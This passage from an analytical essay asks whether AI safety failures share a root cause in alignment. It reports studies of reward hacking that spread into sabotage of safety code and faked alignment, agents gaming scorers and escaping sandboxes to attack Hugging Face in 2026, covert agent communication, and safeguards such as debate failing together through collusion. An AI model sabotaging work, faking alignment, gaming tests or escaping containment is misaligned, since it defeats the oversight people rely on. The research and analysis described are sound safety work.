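The misbehaviour spreads unevenly. Betley's model gave misaligned answers to the selected questions about 20% of the time, but to a larger set of questions fixed in advance only about 6% of the time. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of the same model, showed almost no effect from the same training unless the prompts made it answer in the format of code. The original training method also worked poorly on small open models, which gave many incoherent answers. Turner, Soligo and colleagues got a much stronger effect, up to 40% misaligned answers, by training on bad medical advice and other harmful advice instead of code. The failures to reproduce the effect therefore seem to depend on the model and the training examples, and they don't show that the original result was a fluke.

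Zhang and colleagues found that a model's activations from before the narrow training could help predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. If so, the training is a shared cause of the failures, but how much each behaviour changes depends on what was already in the model.

Betley's group trained another copy of GPT-4o on data that included compliance with harmful requests. This copy obeyed far more harmful requests than the insecure-code model, but it gave far fewer misaligned answers to open questions. The insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests. If a single quantity called "alignment" had fallen in both models, each should have shown both problems.

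### From cheating to sabotage

Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, started from reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the designers didn't intend, for instance by making a program report that it has passed its tests when it hasn't. This fault arises in ordinary training, whereas nobody would deliberately train a product on hidden security holes.

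Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents describing such tricks. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked it a simple question about its goals, in about half of cases its private reasoning described a plan to appear aligned.

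The attempts to fix the model are more informative than these rates. Ordinary training on human feedback in conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted as an agent. The researchers also tried telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, which they call "inoculation prompting". The model went on cheating, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

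These results support a common cause, since cheating led to sabotage without any training in sabotage. But the inoculated model cheated without committing sabotage, so cheating doesn't by itself produce sabotage. The meaning of the cheating seems to matter, as it did with the code for a security class. A model that learns that cheating is allowed in a particular setting should be less likely to become an assistant that breaks rules generally.

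The researchers chose vulnerable tasks and supplied the documents about cheating, so we can't infer from their rates how often a released model would behave this way. Their experiments do show that a developer can start the process unintentionally by rewarding the wrong thing.

### One repair or ten?

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) approached the question by having AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten failures: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

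Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked together on one failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, wrote a training program and ran it for about half an hour on a small open model. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark b, it calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

closed(b) = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

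The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which falls to zero if a method leaves any one benchmark no better than before. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model clearly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

The agents settled on different methods for different failures. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model to imitate its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. For jailbreaks, the agents combined extra safety training with a change to the internal direction that governs refusal.

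The design of the experiment made this result likely, so it is weak evidence that the ten failures are separate problems. Each team worked on one failure, on a model chosen for that failure, and began by surveying papers about it. Chen and colleagues say the dominant literature drove each team's choice of remedy, so the agents may have adopted whatever was popular in each field. A better test would apply the best method against deception to one model and measure all ten failures before and after.

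They also ran two week-long searches for methods that would improve ten behaviours together, on models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. These ten differed from the earlier list and covered more harmful content, such as self-harm, harassment and sexual material. Of the trained versions they scored, 116 of 340 improved on all ten behaviours for the smaller model, and 141 of 227 did for the larger one. So a single round of training can reduce many failures at once, and improvements on these ten behaviours rarely conflicted.

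But the ten could still have different causes, because a single training run can teach a model several separate things. The gains were also very uneven. The best accepted version of the smaller model achieved 54% of the possible improvement on sexual content but only 9% on harmful uplift (help with causing harm).

Refusing more often was the one change the search found that improved nearly every behaviour. The highest-scoring version of the smaller model beat the best accepted version on nine of the ten behaviours, through greater caution rather than better aims. Chen and colleagues rejected it because it also refused more harmless requests.

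A method may not even carry over to another test of the same failure. One team worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark and achieved 71% of the possible improvement. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method achieved −12% and 2%, so the model got worse on one of them. Three larger teams each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark and raised scores on it, but on tests they hadn't seen, their best methods made almost no difference on average.

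This last result is some of the study's best evidence against a common cause, because the agents didn't find a general repair when a narrow one was enough. It doesn't prove that no general repair exists, since the agents were rewarded only for the narrow score and had no incentive to look for one. When they had to improve several benchmarks together, their methods did generalise.

A single failure can have parts that respond to different treatments. In one version of the sycophancy experiment, Chen and colleagues allowed only plain imitation of example answers, though any examples could be used. The best method achieved 37% of the possible improvement on a test about giving feedback but only 1% on a test about judging personal conflicts. Without the restriction, the figures were 68% and 33%.

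For failures with good tests, this kind of search comes close to what people mean by "merely empirical" work. Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced safety researchers for 30 ideas about seven of the failures, and on average the agents beat the best human idea after 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because they could keep improving their methods while the humans could not revise their ideas. Improvements can also fall far short of a solution. The best sycophancy method achieved only 26% of the possible improvement.

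The search also needs a measurable failure. An agent can't raise its score on a problem nobody has noticed, and failures that appear only after days of work may need experiments too slow to repeat hundreds of times. Chen and colleagues add that repairing one failure can worsen another. They give the example of consistency training, which earlier researchers used against both sycophancy and jailbreaks, but which can reinforce a model's existing bad tendencies.

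### Safeguards that fail together

Whether failures share a cause also affects how far developers can rely on several safeguards at once. Dung and Mai contrast the search for a single solution to alignment with "defence in depth", in which a disaster happens only if every layer of protection fails. They give the example of ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1:

if the failures are independent: 0.1¹⁰ = 0.0000000001
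if the techniques always fail together: 0.1

In the second case, nine of the ten techniques add nothing. A much weaker connection is enough to do most of the damage. Let c be the probability of some condition that defeats all n techniques together, and let q be the probability that each one fails when this condition is absent. If those other failures are independent, then:

probability that every technique fails = c + (1 − c) × qⁿ

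With c = 0.01, q = 0.1 and n = 10, the result is almost exactly 0.01, which is a hundred million times the figure for independent failures, even though the shared condition occurs in only one case in a hundred. Adding an eleventh technique of the same kind would barely help, because it reduces only the second term.

Dung and Mai then ask which conditions might defeat seven techniques for making AI systems safe:

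- Human feedback: training on people's ratings of a model's answers.
- AI feedback: another AI does the rating, following principles that people wrote.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation: a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model.
- Debate: two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.
- Iterated amplification: a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the results.
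- Representation engineering: engineers find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty.
- Scientist AI: the proposal by Bengio and colleagues for a system that explains but doesn't act.

This is how they match the techniques with seven conditions:

| Condition | Techniques it may defeat |
|---|---|
| Models generalise from alignment training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI |
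| Capability becomes extreme or jumps suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Models start pretending to be aligned early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| Something triggers emergent misalignment | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging a task is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
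| AIs collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Developers won't accept the extra cost | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |

They leave open whether cost is a problem for debate, and whether capability and collusion are problems for Scientist AI. Their table lists iterated amplification as free of deception and collusion, but their text says it may be prone to both.

They tentatively conclude that many techniques fail under the same conditions. The three that fit most easily into current training (human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation) share five of the seven failure conditions, so a company that uses all three has less protection than it would from three independent techniques. Debate and representation engineering are a better combination, because only dangerous generalisation could make both fail. Nobody knows yet whether the two work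 well together in an advanced model.

The table records Dung and Mai's judgements rather than measurements. They count a technique as vulnerable to a condition if that condition gives it a "non-negligible" chance of failing, which could mean 1% or 90%. They call their analysis exploratory, and they leave out monitoring and safety testing, which might well fail under different conditions.

The first row matters most to whether these failures share a cause. Six of the seven techniques depend on how a model extends its training to new situations, and the experiments on insecure code and cheating show that it can extend a bad lesson surprisingly far. Generalisation is therefore a better candidate for a shared cause than any single bad behaviour. But solving it would not solve the problems in the other rows. Two AIs in a debate could still collude, and a company could still decline to pay for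 a safer design. All seven techniques also aim to prevent harm from an AI's own aims or behaviour, so we can learn little from their common weaknesses about criminals or arms races.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The research organisation METR investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used a message board they were not supposed to have, and that about 700 joined the attack.

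According to METR, part of the explanation is that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, partly because they were inclined to help their "peers". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four patterns of misalignment: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.

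At least two of these patterns may have come from training. OpenAI found that complex forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced them. It believes the unauthorised communication began when agents carried over habits from tasks where they were meant to cooperate. So the four patterns may not have one source, even though they combined in one attack. The cheating also didn't clearly turn into general hostility to people. In the cases METR saw, agents that reasoned about falsifying their records were trying to trick the scorer, not humans. METR's investigators didn't examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse, and they relied heavily on AI to analyse the records.

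Other causes had little to do with the agents' aims. OpenAI ran the tests with reduced safeguards, and METR thinks the missing filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. Some tasks had no legitimate solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. People also missed warnings. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that in late May an internal team noticed agents reaching the internet. After a second alert on 27 June, on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation.

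Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A contractor's test environment was misconfigured, so the models could reach the internet, and Anthropic had deliberately turned off their cybersecurity safeguards for the tests. According to a letter from US Rep. Casar's office, which quotes Anthropic's answers to earlier questions, the first incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months.

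The model's aim is harder to classify in this case. Anthropic reports in the letter that its Mythos 5 model recognised that one action would be a real attack if its environment were real, but "nonetheless convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". If the model sincerely believed this, the attack was a mistake, like buying apples for someone who wants oranges. If it came to believe this because doing so let it finish the task, the fault lies closer to its motives. A record of its reasoning may not be enough to tell which happened.

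| Contributing cause | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| What the models pursued | Cheating on the test, though agents saw that the attack was out of scope | Completing the task, despite signs that the systems might be real |
| Isolation | Agents got past weak barriers | A misconfiguration left the internet open |
| Monitoring | Staff saw early signs but didn't stop the tests | The first incident went unnoticed for about three months |
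| Decisions by people | Reduced safeguards and some impossible tasks | Cybersecurity safeguards turned off |

It would be a mistake to give each cause a percentage. As a simplification, suppose the harm needed three things to go wrong:

harm = models cross the limits AND isolation fails AND nobody stops them in time

Fixing any one of the three would have prevented the harm, so each could be blamed for all of it. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that OpenAI called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security.

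But the causes weren't equally basic. OpenAI's isolation failed because agents attacked it. If they had respected the limits of their task, the weak isolation would have caused no harm on this occasion. That favours the view that an AI's motives are the more basic problem. Intent alignment would probably have been enough to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, though it wasn't necessary, since stronger isolation could also have stopped it. It's doubtful that intent alignment would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, because a well-meaning model can mistake a real system for a simulated one.

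In a third case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a test without cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic, the model again took unauthorised actions. A misconfigured barrier can't explain those actions, although people did choose to run the test without the safeguards.

Developers also have to decide what to rely on before they know what a model will do. In its assessment of the incidents, Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests that include a misconfigured task with no permitted solution, and it is removing training tasks that reward misbehaviour. The new tests improve assurance and the training changes improve what models learn to pursue, but neither fixes a flaw in a contractor's system.

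OpenAI's plans divide the work similarly. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* sets out separate programmes for containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. Its September 2026 proposal for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, lists alignment training, containment and monitoring as distinct elements. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar earlier response, in which OpenAI paused access to a long-running model after unexpected failures, then added new tests, further alignment training, closer monitoring and more control for users.

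As with the lists of safety problems, putting failures under separate headings doesn't show that they are independent. The events of early July are better evidence. After an outage, OpenAI's security team blocked a route that agents had been exploiting and rebuilt the affected system, which also erased the message board. These repairs didn't change what the agents were trained to pursue. When the tests resumed, agents found another way to communicate within days, and the attack on Hugging Face followed.

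## Whether the framing changes research and policy

Whether other safety problems depend on alignment is a separate question from how saying so affects research and policy. Calling alignment the fundamental problem may do no harm even if the claim is false. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI planned separate programmes for containment, monitoring and alignment, and it could have made the same plans while describing alignment that way. The claim could also do harm even if it is true, for instance if a government took it as a reason to leave AI safety to engineers. Judging these effects takes evidence about what researchers, companies and governments do.

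### What critics say the framing does

An article in The Conversation, written shortly before the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, argues that framing safety as "AI alignment" leads people to overlook bias, misuse and the exploitation of workers, which existing systems already involve. The article accepts that alignment research may be useful and objects only to treating alignment as the way to think about safety.

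It also says that treating safety as a technical problem lets engineers decide which risks matter and whose values count, when those questions belong to the public. The framing makes AI companies look like guardians against rogue AI, although their own products may be doing the harm.

Krueger argues in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* that companies give false reassurance when they call a model aligned, because they mean only that it seems aligned in the company's own judgment. But this complaint is mostly about loose use of the word. Treating alignment as the central problem doesn't have to be reassuring, since Yudkowsky thinks both that everything depends on alignment and that nobody is close to solving it.

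Policymakers may also misunderstand what researchers tell them. Jha and colleagues give the example of the EU AI Act, which mentions "alignment with human intent" and calls for suitable technical evaluation methods. Its discussion of auditing doesn't distinguish between the competing ideals that people call alignment. An official who orders an "alignment audit" therefore has no principled way to choose which tests to require.

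In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) list three possible drawbacks of a related framing, which ties AI safety to existential risk (human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster). This framing may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons. It may lead the public to think the field is only about extinction. It may also lead people who doubt predictions of such a disaster to resist safety measures in general.

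The existential risk and alignment framings often go together, but they are different. Someone can fear extinction from an engineered virus and think alignment has little to do with it, and a company can say "alignment" when it only means making a chatbot more helpful. Most of the evidence concerns existential risk, or the split between safety and ethics research, so it is only indirect evidence about the alignment framing.

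### What a good test needs

Suppose a survey found that researchers who accept the framing do less work on misuse than other researchers. To show that the framing caused the difference, we would need to know how strongly each group accepts it and what each group works on. We would also need to rule out that people adopt whichever framing suits the work they already do. For example, a mathematician who studies idealised agents has a reason to favour the view that such agents are central to AI safety.

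Take some invented figures. Among researchers who hold the framing, 10% work on misuse, compared with 30% of the others. If those who hold it had never come across it, 12% of them would be working on misuse. Then:

difference between the groups = 10% − 30% = −20 points
effect of the framing = 10% − 12% = −2 points

The other 18 points come from differences in training, interests and employers. Nobody can observe the 12%, but researchers can best estimate it by randomly choosing which framing each person sees.

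*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) finds a similar gap in the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. In one version of the argument, such talk increases hype and investment in AI. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT increased interest and investment, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about existential risk. Even if the talk did raise investment, critics would still have to show that the investment draws attention away from present harms.

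### Two communities that seldom write together

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate AI safety and AI ethics research are. From 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, they used a list of keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics. They labelled a paper "pure safety" if it matched only safety keywords, "pure ethics" if it matched only ethics keywords, and "mixed" if it matched both. They gave authors the same labels, based on their combined papers.

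They then linked authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper, and calculated the "homophily" of the network:

homophily = links between authors of the same group ÷ all links

The result was 83.1%, well above what they got when they shuffled the labels at random. (Jha and colleagues describe this as a finding about citations. Roytburg and Miller chose joint authorship instead, because they regard citations as a noisier sign of contact between fields.)

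Some of Roytburg and Miller's other results make the divide look smaller. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, all of whom had published repeatedly on these subjects, 51% were mixed, meaning they had touched both safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller also stress that contact between the fields depends on a small elite, but most of that concentration comes from the structure of the network, regardless of what people write about. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, and the figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels.

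The distances between authors are similarly ambiguous. Co-authorship chains of up to five steps connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% under shuffled labels, which supports the idea of a divide. But such chains connected only 15.0% of pairs within ethics, so ethics researchers were slightly easier to reach from safety than from elsewhere in their own field.

The study didn't measure whether researchers think alignment is the fundamental problem. Its safety keywords include "AI misuse", "jailbreaking" and "AI robustness" alongside "goal misalignment", so a researcher who worked only on misuse could count as a pure safety author. The separation between the two fields therefore can't show that safety researchers neglect misuse. The fields might also have separated even without that belief about alignment, because their researchers use different methods and attend different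 conferences.

Jha and colleagues add that separate research communities don't necessarily have conflicting aims. Heart surgeons and dentists rarely write papers together, but healthy teeth aren't bad for the heart. Jha and colleagues therefore think it is too early to propose ways of unifying the two fields, as Roytburg and Miller do, because nobody has yet worked out whether the fields' aims are compatible. Joint conference sessions seem like an easy way to find out.

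### What safety researchers study

A review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh suggests that the framing has not narrowed safety research to alignment. They searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed work, added papers connected to 11 influential ones, and narrowed nearly 2,800 candidates to 383. They then sorted these into eight groups by the risk each paper addressed. The largest group was about noise and outliers, such as a classifier that fails when its training data contains wrong labels. The smallest was "undesirable behaviour", which includes AI that modifies itself, AI that resists correction and the few papers directly about existential risk.

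Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is much broader than its reputation suggests and continues older work on making technology safe. That is right for the literature they searched, but the way they searched helped produce the result. They looked for papers on AI or machine learning containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" brings in a lot of ordinary work on classifiers. The search ended in November 2023 and left out most preprints and online forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, omissions they acknowledge. Many people who hold the framing publish on those forums, so the review could miss a narrowing that happens there.

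A newer and much larger count defines safety more strictly. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, written with Serena Oduro, used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. A paper counted as safety only if it was mainly about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. By this definition there were 2,182 safety papers:

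| Main topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 | 5.8% |
| Safeguards | 124 | 5.7% |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | 5.2% |
| Scheming, control, dangerous-capability tests and biological risk | 28 | 1.3% |
| Everything else | 209 | 9.6% |

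Alignment training makes up less than a fifth of the total, slightly less than red-teaming, which often concerns misuse. These researchers are working on other problems without waiting for alignment to be solved. Work on the dangers that make alignment seem so urgent, such as models that scheme against their developers, makes up only 1.3% of the total at these conferences. The true share is probably higher, because some of that work appears on companies' own websites or as preprints.

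Silva and Oduro's figures also allow a rough test of whether safety research crowds out research on present harms. Safety grew from 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% of all accepted papers to 6.4%. Ethics grew from 318 papers to 1,213 and kept a fairly steady share of roughly 5–7%, so safety gained its share mostly from the rest of AI research. At the machine-learning and language conferences alone, however, ethics had fallen to 4.2% by 2025. Ethics might have grown faster without the competition, but we can't tell from these counts. Safety papers rose most sharply between 2023 and 2024, just after ChatGPT gave researchers a new kind of system to study, which could explain the rise without a change of framing.

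Silva and Oduro are more concerned with what safety research leaves out. Only 11.3% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% of ethics abstracts. Eight safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that part of this follows from the definitions, which class most work on social bias as ethics. The number of safety papers that mention race also depends on the classification, though they regard it as an independent check. If papers about racial bias are classed as ethics, few will remain among the safety papers.

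Their evidence about vocabulary is better. They found 254 papers focused on race in either field, and only 3 described the racial harm in the language of safety. The others include papers showing that safety measures, such as filters for toxic language, can harm speakers of African American English. A developer who reads only safety research could therefore miss such a fault. That would be a real drawback of dividing the field, but it would come from separating "safety" from "bias", which people could do without believing that other safety problems depend on alignment.

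### Money and attention

The number of papers on a safety problem is a poor measure of the money and staff devoted to it. An expensive project may produce only one paper, and a company may never publish its most important work. AI companies rarely publish their spending or staffing by safety problem. Without those figures for 2025 and 2026, outsiders cannot tell whether the framing has left misuse, assurance or loss of human influence short of people.

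Some grants from 2023 suggest that the existential framing did not cause an immediate collapse in funding for work on AI's present harms. In 2021, the Ford Foundation had given the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $0.57 million over five years. In August 2023, a few months after warnings of extinction filled the news, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. The evidence is limited because foundations decide slowly, and the groups might have received still more if extinction had not been in the news.

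Government attention in the same year is just as hard to interpret. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI, since revoked, that dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. At the UK's summit a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects connected to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness together. The organisers reasoned that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle the other harms. Their choice favoured existential risk, but it may reflect what they thought summits are for more than which harms they thought mattered most.

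### Do stories about extinction make people forget present harms?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) ruled out the reverse explanation by assigning stories at random. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their hypotheses beforehand. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, all on one topic, which was either existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in a single newspaper style so that differences in the writing wouldn't affect the answers.

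Afterwards participants rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes are and how large their impact would be. Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. These were the effects of the same headlines on ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group:

| Rating of immediate harms | First measured | Repeated in the third experiment |
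|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their impact (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Their likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |

A distraction effect would produce negative numbers. The only negative result is a fall of 0.42 in perceived impact, which was borderline significant after correction for the number of tests and didn't reappear when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement with more people. The only clearly significant result is an increase of 0.18. In every group, participants thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

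This is good evidence against the simple claim that frightening stories make the public care less about present harms, but much weaker evidence about the alignment framing. The headlines were about catastrophe, not about which technical problem is fundamental. The participants were also members of the public who read five headlines once, whereas a researcher may spend ten years among colleagues who all say that alignment comes first.

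Rating concerns also doesn't require trade-offs. A participant can worry more about extinction and bias at the same time, but a funder with $10 million can't give more to one without giving less to something else. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says the result leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

The existential framing may also fail to move people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that warnings of extinction haven't produced sustained public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They tested messages on 1,063 people, and the results suggest that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, campaigners who want action on takeover may do better to begin with other topics.

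### What developers write into their frameworks

AI companies publish frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, that set out which dangers would make them add safeguards or hold back a model. Silva and Oduro, who draw on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, find that such frameworks converge on three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; and loss of control. The thresholds for weapons and hacking are largely about misuse, which is some evidence that the framing has not made developers neglect it.

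The thresholds are an imperfect guide to what worries a company, because they measure what a model can do, not who would do it. A model that is good at hacking is dangerous if a criminal uses it, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no criminal directing them. A cyber threshold protects against both kinds of attack. The thresholds also don't show how many people work on the safeguards behind them.

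The frameworks fit the complaint about present harms better. According to Silva and Oduro, most of the frameworks have no threshold for discrimination, so a model that systematically disadvantaged Black applicants for housing or jobs wouldn't trigger any of their safeguards. Silva and Oduro name two exceptions. Nvidia's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an ethics committee, and the one from Cohere, another AI company, covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. But a focus on catastrophe would be enough to explain why the rest leave discrimination out, since a company that cared only about bioweapons and thought alignment unimportant would do the same.

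The frameworks also support part of the complaint about power. Companies wrote them internally, without democratic deliberation, and chose which risks count. Again, the framing may not be the reason. A company that believed in six separate safety problems could still write its own rules for all six if the law allowed it. The framing could make this easier to defend, since people are more willing to leave a problem to experts if they think it is purely technical. Nobody has measured how much difference this makes.

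OpenAI's 2023 plan for "superalignment" comes closer to acting on the master-problem view. As The Conversation describes it, the company would first build an AI about as capable as a human, then use it to help align a superintelligence. The plan puts alignment ahead of the question of whose values the superintelligence should have. This shows that the framing can appear in a developer's plans, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would have worked more on other problems without it.

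### What a single problem is good for

Defenders of the framing can argue that, before ChatGPT, having a name for alignment may have kept the few people working on it from moving to better-rewarded work. Krueger recalls that most AI researchers weren't thinking about alignment then, and that many doubted it was a real problem or thought it silly to speak of an AI's goals. A small group was still working on it when language models suddenly made it a practical matter. This history is consistent with the argument, but it can't show what the group would have done without a name for the problem.

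Whether concentration helps depends on how research progresses. Imagine 40 researchers and eight equally important problems. If a problem yields nothing until 20 people work on it together, spreading the researchers out puts five on each problem and achieves nothing, while concentrating them could solve two. But suppose that progress on a problem is the square root of the number of people working on it, so that each extra person adds less than the last:

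all 40 on one problem: √40 ≈ 6.3
five on each of eight problems: 8 × √5 ≈ 17.9

Spreading out is then nearly three times as good as concentrating. Concentrating makes most sense when a field is tiny, and AI safety, with 1,282 papers in 2025, no longer seems to be. It would still make sense if solving alignment also solved the other seven problems, so its benefit depends partly on whether the master-problem view is true.

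The framing could also help policymakers. Someone who understands how hard alignment is can reject any plan that assumes an aligned superintelligence will arrive on schedule. But people who agree about the difficulty still disagree about what governments will accept or how rival companies will behave, and knowing more about alignment won't settle those disagreements.

Naming the hard problem should also make it easier to notice when researchers substitute an easier one. A researcher who wants to prevent takeover can always find a more tractable problem nearby, such as making a chatbot more polite, and gradually come to regard the two as the same. In practice, researchers who moved to easier work kept calling it "alignment". A precise definition would guard against this better than a famous word, provided that nobody uses the definition to set priorities without arguing for them, as Christiano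 conceded he had done.

### An experiment with grant reviewers

A funder could test several of these claims by giving reviewers the same proposals under different framings. Suppose it recruits 300 people who already review AI papers and asks each to divide an imaginary $10 million among 12 proposals, three each on alignment, misuse, assurance and loss of human influence. Beforehand, a separate panel scores every proposal for quality without seeing any of the framings, and the funder uses those scores to choose sets of similar quality.

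The reviewers receive one of three introductions at random. One presents alignment as the fundamental problem on which the others depend. Another presents AI safety as several problems that need separate work. A neutral one says only that the money is for reducing harm from AI. The main result is:

effect = average share for the nine other proposals under the "fundamental problem" introduction − average share for them under the "several problems" introduction

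If reviewers' shares typically vary by about 20 percentage points, the experiment needs about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 8 points:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20 ÷ 8)² = 98

Critics would gain support if the "fundamental problem" group gave the other nine proposals at least 8 points less, especially if it passed over proposals that the separate panel had scored higher. If the groups differed by only a point or two, the charge of neglect would look weak, at least for reviewers. Comparing each group with the neutral group would help show which of the other two introductions had influenced reviewers.

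One of the three alignment proposals should be a decoy that uses the word "alignment" throughout but would only make a chatbot follow instructions better. If the framing makes reviewers less likely to fund easy substitutes for the hard problem, those who read that alignment is fundamental should give the decoy less money than the other reviewers do. If they give it more, the word is drawing money away from the hard problem it was supposed to help fund.

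The same reviewers could help test whether the word "aligned" gives false reassurance. All of them would read the same test results for a model, but half would read that its developer calls it "aligned" and half that it "passed the tests below". The organisers would then ask the reviewers whether they would let the model manage a hospital's records without supervision. If the "aligned" group said yes more often, Krueger would have evidence that the word adds confidence the results don't justify.

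A shift in funding wouldn't by itself prove harm, because it might be an improvement if alignment is the master problem. The separate quality scores are meant to address this, although the panel's members have their own views. Reading one page also influences people much less than a career in the field does, so the experiment could find a small effect even if the effect outside it is larger. A funder could run a more realistic test by randomly assigning universities to receive differently worded versions of a real call for proposals, then comparing what their researchers apply to work on.
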